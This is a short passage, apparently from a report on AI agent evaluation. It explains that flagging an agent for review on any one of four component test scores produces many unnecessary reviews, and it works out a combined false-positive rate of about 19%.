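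Acting on any single high score has the opposite problem, because it flags too many agents. With four components, if each test wrongly flags 5% of the agents that should pass it, about 19% of the agents that should pass all four would face an unnecessary review. That may be acceptable if one component is enough to cause severe harm. But if the harm requires two components together, most reviews would be unnecessary even with perfect tests, because an agent can score high on one component without being dangerous.
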